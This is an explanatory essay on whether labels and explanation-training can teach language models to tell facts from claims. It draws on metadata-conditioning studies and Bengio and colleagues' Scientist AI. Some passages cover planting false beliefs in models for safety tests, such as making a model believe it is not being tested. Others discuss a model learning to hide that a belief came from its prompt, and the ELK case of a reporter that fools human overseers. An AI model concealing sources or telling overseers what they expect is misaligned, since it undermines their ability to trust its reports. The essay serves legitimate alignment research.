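Suppose that in the flooded corpus, where 90 percent of sentences beginning "The Earth is" continue with "flat", the "flat" sentences all come from one forum and the "round" ones all come from an observatory. Without labels, the lowest possible average penalty is about 0.33. If each sentence starts with the name of its site, the model can predict every ending and bring the penalty close to zero, so training strongly pushes it to learn which site goes with which ending. But it doesn't learn which site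 is right, and when a sentence comes without a name, its best guess is still "flat" at 90 percent.

### Web addresses in front of the text

The simplest label is the web address, which most pretraining collections already record. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" in front of each document. This technique, metadata conditioning, gives the model information about a document before its text. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens, but did not train it to predict the addresses. For the last tenth of training they left the addresses out, so that the model would also work without them. A model trained with addresses to the end and then tested without them averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 for a model trained normally.

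With the last step included, the average was 56.7. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so training with the addresses took a third less data. On TruthfulQA, one of the ten tests, the score rose from 35.2 to 38.5. That could be luck, since Gao and colleagues trained each model only once and TruthfulQA is a small test.

They then replaced each address with a random string, so that every page from Wikipedia might start with "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The average score was again 56.7. Gao and colleagues found this surprising and concluded that labels only need to group documents together. It seems less surprising because a model starts pretraining without knowing any words. "Wikipedia" is also an arbitrary string to it at first, and it can learn what kind of text follows "7dsjuj3a-olp0" in the same way. The test shows that a label doesn't need a meaning in advance, though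 the model may still give it one during training.

The model trained on real addresses learned something about what they mean. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7 percent with no address, 60.9 percent when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 percent when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Adding an invented address suited to each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com, also raised the average score across all ten tests from 56.7 to 57.2 percent. A random string could not help in this way for a site the model had never seen, because it would share no words with familiar sites. Developers who want a model to make sensible guesses about new sources should therefore use readable names.

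Nobody knows exactly why the addresses speed up learning. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to give more weight to useful sites, or may organize the material better without distinguishing good sites from bad. Only the first would help much with separating facts from claims, and average test scores don't show which explanation is right.

### Quality scores

A fact-labeller's output seems closer to a score for each document than to a web address. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared the two by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, leaving the label empty for a tenth of the text during training. With full web addresses, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on all 100 billion. Neither quality scores nor labels for a page's topic and format gave a noticeable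 gain, and putting the score next to the address cancelled the address's benefit. Fan and colleagues also tried the January method, which leaves out addresses in the last stage of training, but could not reproduce its gain, perhaps because they used different data and tests.

The quality scores had failed largely because they were rounded to whole numbers. The dataset kept only pages scoring 3, 4 or 5. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used the unrounded scores, written as two-digit numbers from about 25 to 50. The model then matched the 100-billion-token result after 60 billion tokens, as it had with addresses. More detailed topic labels also helped.

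| Label in front of the text | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Site name only | 47.2 |
| Quality score, 3 levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, about 25 levels | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 |
| Five tokens with no meaning | 47.1 |

All these gains are small, and the last row makes them harder to interpret. The same five tokens preceded every document, so they carried no information, yet they gave two-thirds of the improvement that the detailed quality score gave. The model apparently used them as scratch space, because its attention to them differed between good and bad documents. Part of a label's benefit may therefore have little to do with its content. The full address has a different advantage, since it often contains words from the page's title, which reveal some of the text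 that follows.

A mark with only two values, "fact" and "claim", is coarser than the three-level score that had no effect. If the effect depends on detail, such a mark probably won't speed up training, although the speaker, place and date in a communication act might. But faster training is only a side benefit here. The quality scores were a language model's ratings of how educational each page was, and neither experiment tested whether the labels changed which statements a model treats as true.

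### When the label is missing

People usually type questions into a model without saying what kind of document the answer should come from. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested how models trained on labelled text handle unlabelled prompts, using an artificial language whose rules they controlled. They generated each sentence in five steps and used one of two sets of rules at each step, which made 32 possible grammars. The label in front of a sentence could show which set was used at none, one, three or all five steps. They hid the labels on half of the training sentences. They then gave each model the beginning of a sentence, without a label, and checked whether its continuation was grammatical.

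| Steps revealed in training | After 5 tokens | After 10 tokens | After 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Detailed labels ruined the model's performance on very short prompts and made little difference, or helped slightly, on longer ones. Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the model's task in two:

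P(continuation | prompt) = sum over labels of P(label | prompt) × P(continuation | prompt, label)

When the label is present in training, the model practises using it but doesn't need to guess it from the text, so it guesses badly when it later sees a short prompt without a label. The researchers confirmed this by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. After five tokens, the classifiers could recover the grammar from a model trained without labels, but did no better than chance on models trained with detailed labels. But all the models predicted the next token equally well at that position, so it is unclear how they could differ so much in whole sentences.

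The same pattern appears in real text. Fan and colleagues found that adding web addresses to training text helped only when the prompt included five worked examples, where the model scored 47.8 against 46.7 for an ordinary model. With the question alone, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7.

Scientist AI avoids part of this problem because its users must write their questions in factual syntax, which marks statements about the world. An ordinary chatbot trained on the same text would be more exposed, because a user could type "is the Earth flat" with no label, and the chatbot would have to infer from those few words whether to answer with a fact or with what a forum member would say.

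### Tags that mark reliable definitions

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first released in 2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues directly tested whether a label can change what a model treats as true. They further trained, or fine-tuned, an existing model of 2.8 billion parameters in two stages.

The first stage trained the model on definitions that gave famous people meaningless aliases, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of six characters. One tag appeared only on correct definitions and the other only on false ones. For example, if "xyz" was correctly defined as Cleopatra, the answers were about a queen, while the answers for an "abc" falsely defined as Socrates might be about someone who had lived in the UK. The full dataset covered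 4,000 people, with six questions about each.

The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases for other people, with no questions or answers. The model later answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions carried the reliable tag. If the tags had no effect, it should have learned both kinds of definition equally well. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it was larger when the researchers simply asked for the name behind an alias.

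Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. The model learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition equally well. It had memorized the unreliable source's definitions but relied on them less when answering questions. A model trained on communication acts should treat doubtful claims in roughly this way.

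They then made the tags less consistent. When each tag was right half the time, the tags had no effect on the model, which relied on whether a definition agreed with the questions and answers. When the reliable tag was right 95 percent of the time and the other was wrong 95 percent of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on that agreement, and absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag. A label that is nearly always right therefore makes a model more likely to absorb the few errors that carry it. In a corpus where 1 in 170 certified facts is false, the model would probably absorb most of the false ones as true, even if other text contradicted them.

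In the second stage, the researchers also used a third tag that the model had never seen. Unexpectedly, when they asked for the names behind the aliases, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable one. When they mixed the two stages, it did better with the reliable tag, as expected. Until someone explains this, the experiment is better evidence that a model can learn to discount a bad source than that it can learn to trust a good one more.

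The best clue to the mechanism comes from comparing the adjustments that training makes to a model's internal numbers. After the first stage, an adjustment that helped the model predict a reliable-tagged definition tended to point in the same direction as one that would help it answer questions about that person. The match was weaker for definitions tagged unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know what causes the difference, and they point out that they studied only toy data.

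### Documents that look credible

Real documents rarely carry a tag that is right 95 percent of the time. They have other signs of credibility, such as a quote from a professor or the name of a university. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such signs matter when a model learns something false.

The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning. One language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that all treat a false statement as true, and another model trains on them. One of the 24 false statements was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They trained a 70-billion-parameter chat model on 40,000 of these documents for each statement, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

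Besides repeating the sentence about cakes, the trained model used 450°F when writing software for an oven, and it usually defended the number when another model argued against it for several turns. The method worked less well for blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. A model trained on this claim used the cube law in physics problems but could still identify it as an error when asked to criticize a text.

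To test credibility, Slocum and colleagues had a language model revise the documents. One version mentioned only real, well-known people and institutions, another used believable invented ones, and a third mentioned none. The three versions worked equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. It mattered much more that the documents stated the claim directly and did not contradict one another.

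The number of documents may have hidden some effect of credibility. If a reader treated every document as independent evidence, and thought each one only 1 percent more likely to appear if the claim were true, a thousand documents would multiply the odds of the claim by about 21,000. With 40,000 documents, it would hardly matter how trustworthy each one looked. In these experiments, false statements usually took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so a fairer test would compare credible and anonymous sources in that range, preferably with some documents that disagree.

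### Statements that a model learns to take as known

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, went further and tried to make a model treat any statement inside a "facts" tag as its own knowledge. Safety researchers sometimes need a model to hold a false belief during a test, such as the belief that it isn't being tested, and training a new model for each false belief is slow.

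They had language models write about 10,000 false facts and, for each one used in training, many documents that treated it as true. Each training example was a fact inside the tag followed by one of its documents. They also mixed in true facts, so the model would not learn that the tag meant "false", and ordinary conversations in which the tag was absent, empty or irrelevant. They trained the main model, which had 8 billion parameters, on about 1,000 of the facts.

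The researchers then gave models false facts that the models had never seen. An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9 percent of the time. The rate rose to 65 percent after training on 100 different facts and to 86 percent after training on 10,000.

The tag worked less well on harder tests. Models trained with it abandoned the false fact more often under pressure than models trained on that fact alone, especially when it contradicted basic knowledge. In practical tasks, such as fixing a computer program, they often cited the provided facts as their source. They did this most with invented events dated after their training data ended, which they could not present as knowledge from that data.

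Sutradhar and Roger counted it as a failure when the model named the prompt as its source. But this is the right behaviour for separating facts from claims, because the model is using a statement while keeping track of where it came from. They tried to remove it with further training that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the tag. The belief rate rose, but they warn that the model may only have learned not to mention the tag.

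They also looked for signs that the models were processing a statement as false, using a tool that translates intermediate stages of the calculation into words. When the tag contained a falsehood, words such as "false" and "incorrect" came up often in the original model but hardly ever in the trained one. This suggests that the tag had some effect on how the trained model processed the statement, as well as on what it wrote.

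### Why some labels work and others don't

Random six-character strings changed what a model believed, while the names of famous universities did not, although a human reader would probably trust the universities more. The main difference is what each label predicted during training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags predicted which definitions would agree with the answers elsewhere in the data. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, famous and invented institutions all backed the same false claim, so using the source could not improve the model's predictions. The model may have learned something about reputations in pretraining, but not enough to outweigh thousands of consistent documents.

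It helps a little if the model has already learned what a label means. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also replaced their random tags with "is" and "is not" and skipped the first stage, so the model had to rely on what it had already learned about these words. When asked who was behind an alias, it did better on the "is" statements. On questions about facts such as the person's country, the words made no difference. If a model doesn't fully apply even "is not" to what it learns, a developer can't expect it to use "claim" or "verified" correctly unless the training data includes examples of how.

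The number of different facts in the training data also matters. Sutradhar and Roger trained models on 40 false facts and varied the number of documents about each. On unseen facts, the belief rate was 21 percent with one document per fact and only 32 percent with 500. Going from 100 facts to 10,000 helped much more. A model can memorize what the tag means for 40 facts, but with thousands, learning a general rule is easier.

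Labels also differ in whether they stop a model from treating a false statement as true when the label is absent. Slocum and colleagues put a short marker in front of every false document, mainly to stop the model from bringing up cakes in unrelated conversations, but the model still treated the falsehood as true without the marker. Sutradhar and Roger kept the false belief tied to the tag, but only at the lowest of the three learning rates they tried (the learning rate controls how much each example changes the model). When they doubled that rate, the model began to assert false facts without the tag. Results with the tag were the same at all three rates, so a developer who tested only labelled prompts would not notice that the model was also asserting the falsehoods without it.

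The effect of training stage is less clear. In pretraining, a model trains on labels and text together from the start, and it sees enough of each large source to learn what the label means. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned about baking temperatures, and has to change what it learned. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did find their effect in a tiny model trained from scratch on a number puzzle, though it was weak. In their main setting, the effect also weakened as each training update averaged over more examples, and pretraining averages over hundreds of long passages per update. But the models trained with more examples per update learned everything less well, so the weakening may not apply to real pretraining.

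### What this means for a corpus of facts and claims

These experiments suggest that a developer should use the factual form very consistently, since a model ignores a tag that is right only half the time. The training text should also contain many cases where a statement in that form helps the model predict other text. If a certified temperature record never helps it predict a news story, an energy bill or another measurement, the model can treat the factual form as just another style of writing.

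A more serious problem is that certified facts would come mostly from a few subjects. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that, outside mathematics and formal science, nearly all training text would consist of communication acts. Suppose every certified record is a theorem, a computation or an instrument reading. A model could then predict the text well by learning that the factual form means "short, precise statement with numbers in it". If asked in that form whether a minister took a bribe, it might give a precise-sounding answer with no special connection to the truth. The solution Bengio and colleagues propose is untested and depends on also training the model to explain claims.

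Sutradhar and Roger's results are only partly reassuring about this. Their tag worked on facts the model had never seen, but most of those came from the same generator and the same 31 subjects as the training facts. On false facts from two public datasets, the belief rate also rose with more training but was lower.

A model would also have to be able to identify the source of what it learned. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets and trained them to name the dataset behind an answer when a special marker came before the question. The models named the correct dataset about 96 percent of the time. Recognizing the topic was usually enough, because the datasets covered different subjects, such as medical conversations and questions about fictional authors. A small separate classifier did slightly better. Contested claims would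 require telling apart sources that disagree about the same subject, which would be much harder.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open-weight model whose pretraining text carried labels for content type, language, subject and source. None of these labels separates statements of fact from reports of what somebody said. Nobody has yet published a test of that distinction in large-scale pretraining. Gao, Fan and their colleagues pretrained models on real text but measured exam scores, while the experiments that measured belief used fine-tuning, mostly on facts and documents written for those experiments.

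A first test would not be especially expensive. Pretraining a model like Gao and colleagues' takes about 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or $4,500 at an assumed $3 an hour. Rewriting the whole corpus with a language model would cost more, since generating just a two- or three-word topic for each document took them about as long as the training. But a program can turn a web page into a simple communication act by adding the site and date in front, without analyzing the page's text. The developer would then add a few million measurements and proofs in factual form, train one model on the result and a second on the same text without the two forms, and compare the models' outputs on subjects that the certified records don't cover.

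## Training a model to explain why people make claims

Even millions of certified records may give a model no practice at judging whether a minister took a bribe, because nobody can prove such a claim or read the answer off an instrument. Bengio and colleagues want to supply that practice indirectly, by having the model work out why people made the claims reported in its training text. One explanation it must always consider is that the claim is true.

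### The Predictor and the Explainer

Scientist AI divides this work between two trained parts. The Predictor takes a statement, and any others it should treat as given, and returns a probability. The Explainer proposes hidden statements that might account for something, and may arrange them in a diagram showing which ones influence others. The Predictor, rather than the Explainer, assigns probabilities to these proposals. The Explainer is there to save computation, since no computer could sum over every statement that might matter.

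Suppose the dataset records that a newspaper columnist wrote "the harbour bridge is unsafe". Training on this record would go roughly like this:

1. The Explainer proposes hidden statements that might account for the column, such as "the columnist owns shares in the ferry company" or "an engineer warned her".
2. It must also include "the harbour bridge is unsafe", written in factual syntax.
3. The Predictor gives a probability to each hidden statement, and to the columnist writing what she did if those statements are true or false.
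4. The training algorithm adjusts the Predictor so that these probabilities fit together and account for the record better.

The second step is a formal requirement of the design and doesn't push the model to treat the columnist's claim as true. Bengio explained in the 80,000 Hours interview that the network must assign the claim a probability, and that it also looks for other explanations. If many people say the Earth is flat, a better explanation may be that they are a group who hold false beliefs for psychological and cultural reasons.

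Without the requirement, the Explainer could account for every flat-Earth post with "the writer is a regular on a flat-Earth forum" and never mention the shape of the Earth. The model would then not be trained to use factual syntax on subjects with no certified facts.

Once trained, the Predictor can quickly answer a question with a probability straight from the neural network. Alternatively, the Explainer can propose several sets of hidden statements, and the system averages the Predictor's answers over them. Bengio and colleagues compare the two methods to judging a mathematical conjecture by first impression and by a proof sketch. The sketch can justify much more confidence, and the user can read it afterwards.

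The fourth step is the least complete. Bengio and colleagues require a training penalty that is zero when the Predictor matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise, but they don't give a formula for it. Somebody still has to find one that meets this requirement and takes a reasonable amount of computation.

### One claim with two possible causes

For example, say the model starts with a 0.5 probability that the bridge is unsafe, before reading anything. Half of the people who write about the bridge own ferry shares and call it unsafe 90 percent of the time, whatever its condition, while the others are more careful.

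| Chance that the writer calls the bridge unsafe | If it is unsafe | If it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Writer owns ferry shares | 90% | 90% |
| Writer owns none | 80% | 10% |

When the model doesn't know which kind of writer it is dealing with, it has to average over both:

P(claim | unsafe) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85

P(claim | safe) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the bridge is unsafe rises from 0.5 to 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.50), or about 0.63. If the columnist then turns out to own no ferry shares, the probability rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89. If she turns out to own some, it goes back to 0.5, because she would probably have written the same column about a sound bridge.

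The column also raises the probability that the columnist is a shareholder from one half to two thirds, because shareholders make this claim more often than other people. Averaging the two cases with these new weights gives the same result as before: 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.89 ≈ 0.63. The slower way of answering does the same kind of averaging, but over a sample of hidden statements because it can't list them all.

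Now suppose ten people write that the bridge is unsafe. If each one's shareholding is independent of the others', every claim multiplies the odds by 1.7, and ten claims raise the probability to 0.995. But suppose they belong to one family, in which either everyone owns ferry shares or nobody does:

P(ten claims | unsafe) = 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.228

P(ten claims | safe) = 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.174

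The probability is now 0.57, lower than after a single claim. Ten people without shares would all speak up about an unsafe bridge 11 percent of the time, while ten shareholders would do so 35 percent of the time. Their unanimity is therefore evidence that they own shares. Nobody in this family copied anybody else, so a program that only looks for copied text would miss the problem.

I made up the percentages in the table. A real model would have to learn them, and it couldn't do so from one claim per bridge alone. In this example, people call a bridge unsafe 67.5 percent of the time, but the model would fit that figure equally well if nobody owned ferry shares and 82 percent of bridges were unsafe. Inspections that settle some of the claims would rule out this alternative. Several independent writers per bridge would also help, because the pattern of agreement between them is further evidence.

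The example also reveals a limit of the requirement. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the bridge being unsafe. The chance it should give to the claim is then

- 0.1 + 0.7p if the writer owns no shares,
- 0.5 + 0.35p if the model doesn't know,
- 0.9 if the writer owns shares.

In the last case p has no effect on the prediction, so the model learns nothing about p from the record. The requirement makes the model consider the truth of the claim as a possible cause, but it can't ensure that the truth helps explain why the person made the claim. If everyone who writes about a subject has a stake in it, the model would see factual syntax throughout training and still learn almost nothing about the facts of that subject from what people say.

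### Assumptions about facts and words

Bengio and colleagues assume that with enough data, the best explanations of why people make claims will usually give a central role to facts about the world. One of their reasons is that what people believe generally depends on how things are, so facts come earlier in the chain of causes than statements do. They also argue that one fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain what people write about it in many places, whereas an explanation made only of earlier statements has to account for each place separately. Finally, facts constrain one another. When two people contradict each other, the records of what they said can both be accurate, but their claims can't both be true.

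The first reason is convincing for rain in Montreal but much less so for political doctrines. Also, under the assumption, anything other than an act of communication counts as a fact about the world, including mental states such as a forum's members wanting to fit in. The assumption could therefore be correct even if the truth of what the members say does nothing to explain why they say it. This is the right result for claims that the Earth is flat, but it means that the assumption guarantees less than its name, "factual latent dominance", seems to imply.

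The Predictor might use the sentence "the bridge is unsafe" in a way that helps it predict text but differs from what a reader would take it to mean. The second assumption is that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor won't confidently rule out the intended meaning unless the data justify doing so. Bengio and colleagues expect the meaning to be constrained by everything the sentence has to fit, such as its translations, its consequences, the sentences that contradict it, and any measurements. A model that gave the sentence an unusual meaning would need extra complexity to keep all of these consistent. They present both assumptions as premises for researchers to test, and use the word "proposition" only for results that follow strictly from their definitions.

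| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Training brings the Predictor's answers close to the posterior on the questions users ask | Assumed |
| Facts about the world are central to the best explanations | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| Sentences in factual syntax keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| Overconfident answers become vanishingly rare | Proved from the first assumption |
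| The Predictor approaches ideal performance on observable statements that follow from the data | Proved, for unlimited data and computation |
| The Predictor can judge whether the posterior of an uncertain claim lies in a given range | Argued |
| The Predictor is accurate overall | Argued from the results above |

The proof about overconfidence is only a few lines long because the result follows almost directly from the first assumption. An answer counts as overconfident if, for example, the Predictor gives a claim a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9. These probabilities differ by more than 0.05, and under the first assumption, gaps of any fixed size become vanishingly rare.

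The argument about provable statements extends to uncertain claims, including those about opinions, motives and other things that nobody can observe. Nobody may ever find out whether a minister took a bribe, but "given this dataset, the probability that he did is below 0.9" is a mathematical statement with a definite answer, so a system with enough computation could in principle deduce it.

All of these results compare the Predictor with the posterior. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes a system that "predicts the truth", a stronger claim than the mathematics supports. Bengio and colleagues write that the posterior can be wrong if the data are insufficient or the starting probabilities are bad.

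### Falsehoods that fit together

The best available evidence on whether a model favours the truth as an explanation comes from Krestnikov's experiments with correct and incorrect mathematics. A small model favoured correct solutions over random errors, but not over most consistent errors. One consistent error was to expand a(b + c) as ab + c, which makes 3 × (2 + 5) equal 11 instead of 21. Answers from a student who always makes this mistake are as predictable as correct answers.

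Krestnikov first explained the results by compression. A model can store one correct rule in little space, but it has to memorize random errors one at a time. This is close to the argument that a single fact can explain many records. Two experiments seemed to support the compression explanation, but Krestnikov has since withdrawn both as evidence.

In one experiment, the wrong solutions followed several false rules instead of one. When the number of false rules went from one to two, the share of comparisons in which the correct solution beat a false one rose from 47 to 79 percent. But with two false rules, comparing the correct solution with one false solution at a time gives it an unfair advantage. A model with no preference might give 50 percent to the correct answer and 25 percent to each of two false answers, so the correct answer would win every comparison. Adding up all the possible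 false answers removes this advantage, and the correct solution's share was then 47.9 percent with one false rule and 47.8 percent with two.

The other experiment used a single false rule that contained between 1 and 64 stored numbers. As the rule got longer, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6 to 71.8 percent when it was compared only with the one false answer in the training text. The share fell slightly, from 55.6 to 51.3 percent, when the correct answer was compared with every answer the rule could have produced. Longer false rules were harder to learn, so the model spread its guesses over more wrong answers, but it didn't come to prefer the correct one.

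This correction doesn't change the 59 percent figure for random errors, because that figure was already calculated against all the possible false answers, an average of 12 per problem. It would have been 77.6 percent if calculated against only the false answer in the training text. The preference is real but small, and two smaller models also showed it on a second collection of problems.

The important factor seems to be whether the model can predict the error. With models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov compared false answers chosen at random with false answers that depended on one visible digit of the problem. The correct answer's share was 54 to 57 percent with the random errors and 43 to 45 percent with the digit-based ones. The lower share may only mean that the models became less sure of the correct answer, not that they came to favour the false one. The correct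 answer still beat the specific false answer set by the digit by about two to one.

A majority of wrong solutions also affects a model much more when the errors agree. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model still gave the correct one 36 percent of the probability, compared with the 20 percent it would have given by copying the frequencies. When 80 percent of the solutions followed one false rule, a very small model preferred the false solution in 90 percent of comparisons.

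Krestnikov found the same lack of preference with ordinary prose. Half of the training paragraphs came from Wikipedia unchanged. In the other half, a program made the same substitutions throughout, always changing France to Japan and Paris to Tokyo. The models ranked the original paragraph above the altered one in 46 to 49 percent of cases.

A shared ideology works much like the consistent false rule. Its followers answer even new questions alike, so a model can predict thousands of their posts from one hidden statement about what they believe. A coordinated campaign has the same effect if its writers follow the same instructions. Suppose there are two schools of mathematicians of equal size, one using the correct rule and the other using ab + c, and each says that the other is confused. "The first school is right and the second is confused" explains all these records exactly as well as the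 reverse, so under Bayes' rule the records don't change the probabilities the model initially gave the two explanations.

Unlike Scientist AI, Krestnikov's models learned by ordinary pretraining on text that didn't name its sources, and nothing prompted them to look for hidden causes. These differences could matter, because a model trained on solutions labeled by author could at least learn that there were two schools. But this would only help it predict each school's solutions better. It would still need other information to determine which school was right.

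### Measurements and links to other facts

One certified record can decide between the schools' rules. If the dataset includes a program's output of 21 for 3 × (2 + 5), the second school's rule is wrong, however many people follow it.

Disputes about the physical world are harder, because believers can explain away a reported measurement. Suppose five independent measurements contradict the flat-Earth doctrine unless each report is wrong for a separate reason, and each reason has a 1 in 10 chance of being true. The odds of the doctrine then fall by a factor of 100,000. But if a single excuse covers all five, such as one agency falsifying every report, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, the odds fall by a factor of only 1,000. Conspiracy theories often rely on this kind of excuse. Measurements by people with different employers and instruments are useful because no simple excuse covers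 them all.

Links between subjects help for a similar reason. A false rule may be consistent on its own but conflict with something the model has learned elsewhere. Krestnikov tested this by adding steps to the problems that checked an answer using another area of mathematics. The correct solution won 60 to 71 percent of comparisons against a consistent false rule, up from 47 to 51 percent. In a separate test, the success rate on derivatives rose from 35 to 56 percent when correct problems from other areas made up a quarter of the training text, but it rose less when they made up half. These results are only suggestive, because both tests used the kind of comparison that had exaggerated the earlier results, and Krestnikov hasn't repeated them with the stricter measure.

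Subjects also differ in how many links they have. A claim that a bridge is unsafe has consequences for inspection reports, repair bills and perhaps ferry traffic. A claim about a private conversation between two politicians may have no recorded consequences. Bengio and colleagues say that where such support is weak, the Predictor should express uncertainty or the system should decline to answer. That would be a good outcome, but it depends on the Predictor detecting that the support is weak.

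### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even a model that has worked out what is true might not report it when asked. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system learns to predict what the vault's camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. The system might represent the theft internally, since this would help it predict other things, but the people watching the screen would see nothing wrong.

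The obvious remedy is to train a second program, a reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?". But people can supply correct answers only in cases they understand. In those cases, a reporter that accurately translates the internal state gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person looking at the screen would say, so the training answers can't be used to distinguish the two. Their answers differ only when somebody has fooled the people. Christiano and colleagues feared that training might favour the second kind because it could be simpler. It only needs a model of human judgement, while the first kind has to translate a possibly very unfamiliar description of the world into human concepts.

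In Scientist AI, the corresponding risk is that factual syntax comes to mean "well-informed people would agree that". This is an ordinary meaning that needs no extra complexity. It holds up well under paraphrase and translation, and well-informed people accept most of the consequences of what they believe. But it gives the wrong answer when the experts are wrong. If asked in factual syntax how many chromosomes human cells contained in 1950, the model should say 46, although experts at the time would have said 48. Questions like this are easy now that experts have corrected themselves, so the risk matters mainly for questions on which they are still mistaken.

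Bengio and colleagues say that their design partly solves one important aspect of the problem. The Explainer has to state the hidden causes in ordinary language, and the Predictor has to give each of them a probability. The answer depends on these probabilities, so the stated causes have to affect it. Suppose the Predictor gives a probability of 0.9 that the bridge has a certain kind of crack, and 0.95 that a bridge with such cracks is unsafe. The probability that the bridge is unsafe must then be at least 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. If the Predictor gives it 0.2, its answers contradict one another and it incurs a penalty.

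This is an improvement on chatbots that write out their reasoning, where the stated reasons may have little to do with the answer. But a check for contradictions can't catch wrong answers that agree with one another, just as Krestnikov's models couldn't reject a consistent false rule. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the model might represent beliefs in a form it can't put into words, and that they haven't fully solved the problem.

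They argue that their safety result doesn't need a full solution. To cause serious harm, the Predictor would have to call many dangerous actions safe in a coordinated way, and they expect very few possible Predictors to do this. For example, they consider a mental-health chatbot with 100 users and 100 critical judgements for each user. If 1 percent of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that their theorem doesn't assume independence, and it couldn't easily do so, because one misunderstanding can produce thousands of errors at once. A Predictor that took "this reply is safe" to mean "an expert would call this reply safe" would be wrong wherever experts are. They reply that such a misunderstanding is dangerous only if it happens to favour the harmful outcome, and that nothing in training pushes it in that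 direction. That seems reasonable for deliberate deception, but it is less reassuring for mistakes that the model learned from people, who often have reasons to call harmful things safe.

### Experiments on hidden explanations

Researchers have already trained language models to infer unstated causes of text, though for other purposes. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025), Ruan, Band and colleagues treated a web page about mathematics as the short product of much longer thinking. They had a stronger language model write out the thoughts that might have led to each passage, then continued training a model of about a billion parameters on the thoughts and passages together. It solved 25.4 percent of the competition problems in the MATH dataset, compared with 5.7 percent after training on the same amount of original text alone. Some of this gain may have come from knowledge in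 the stronger model.

In another version, the small model proposed its own thoughts. For each passage it wrote several candidates, and the researchers gave each one the weight

weight = P(thought and passage) ÷ P(proposing the thought after seeing the passage)

They picked a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight, trained the model on the result, and repeated the process. The division corrects for the model's tendency to propose some thoughts whether or not they explain much. The model improved for at least three rounds, and more candidates per passage gave larger gains.

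The experiment closely resembles the Explainer, since both propose hidden text and favour whatever best accounts for the visible text. But the hidden text in this experiment was an author's reasoning, with no record of whether the author was right. For a flat-Earth post, the most likely hidden text is a flat-Earther's reasoning. A model trained this way could become very good at reconstructing how people reach false conclusions without ever assigning a probability to those conclusions. Getting it to assign one would take something like the requirement of Bengio and colleagues.

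In related work, Hu, Jain and colleagues, including Bengio, trained language models to sample hidden lines of reasoning in proportion to their posterior probability (*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, 2024). More common methods look for the single best one. In one test, classifying sentences from film reviews as objective or subjective, the method did better than ordinary fine-tuning when there were very few labelled examples. Bengio and colleagues also cite an early implementation of learning a posterior over causal explanations, by Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022). It worked with small sets of variables, such as 11 proteins in human cells, which is very far from handling every statement people can write in ordinary language.

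### Other objections

Bengio and colleagues raise and answer the objection that this step is large. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over so many statements, and the data will always be limited. They reply that their accuracy results describe what happens as data and computation grow, that the Explainer reduces the error, and that a cautious system can leave a margin or decline to answer. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open how large the error would be in a system somebody could afford to build.

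Another worry is that a model trained in this way would be less capable than an ordinary one. Bengio and colleagues answer that contextualized text keeps everything in the original and adds information. One could recover an ordinary language model by using the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible word is to come next in a text. They have not tested whether a trained Predictor would do this as well as an existing language model.

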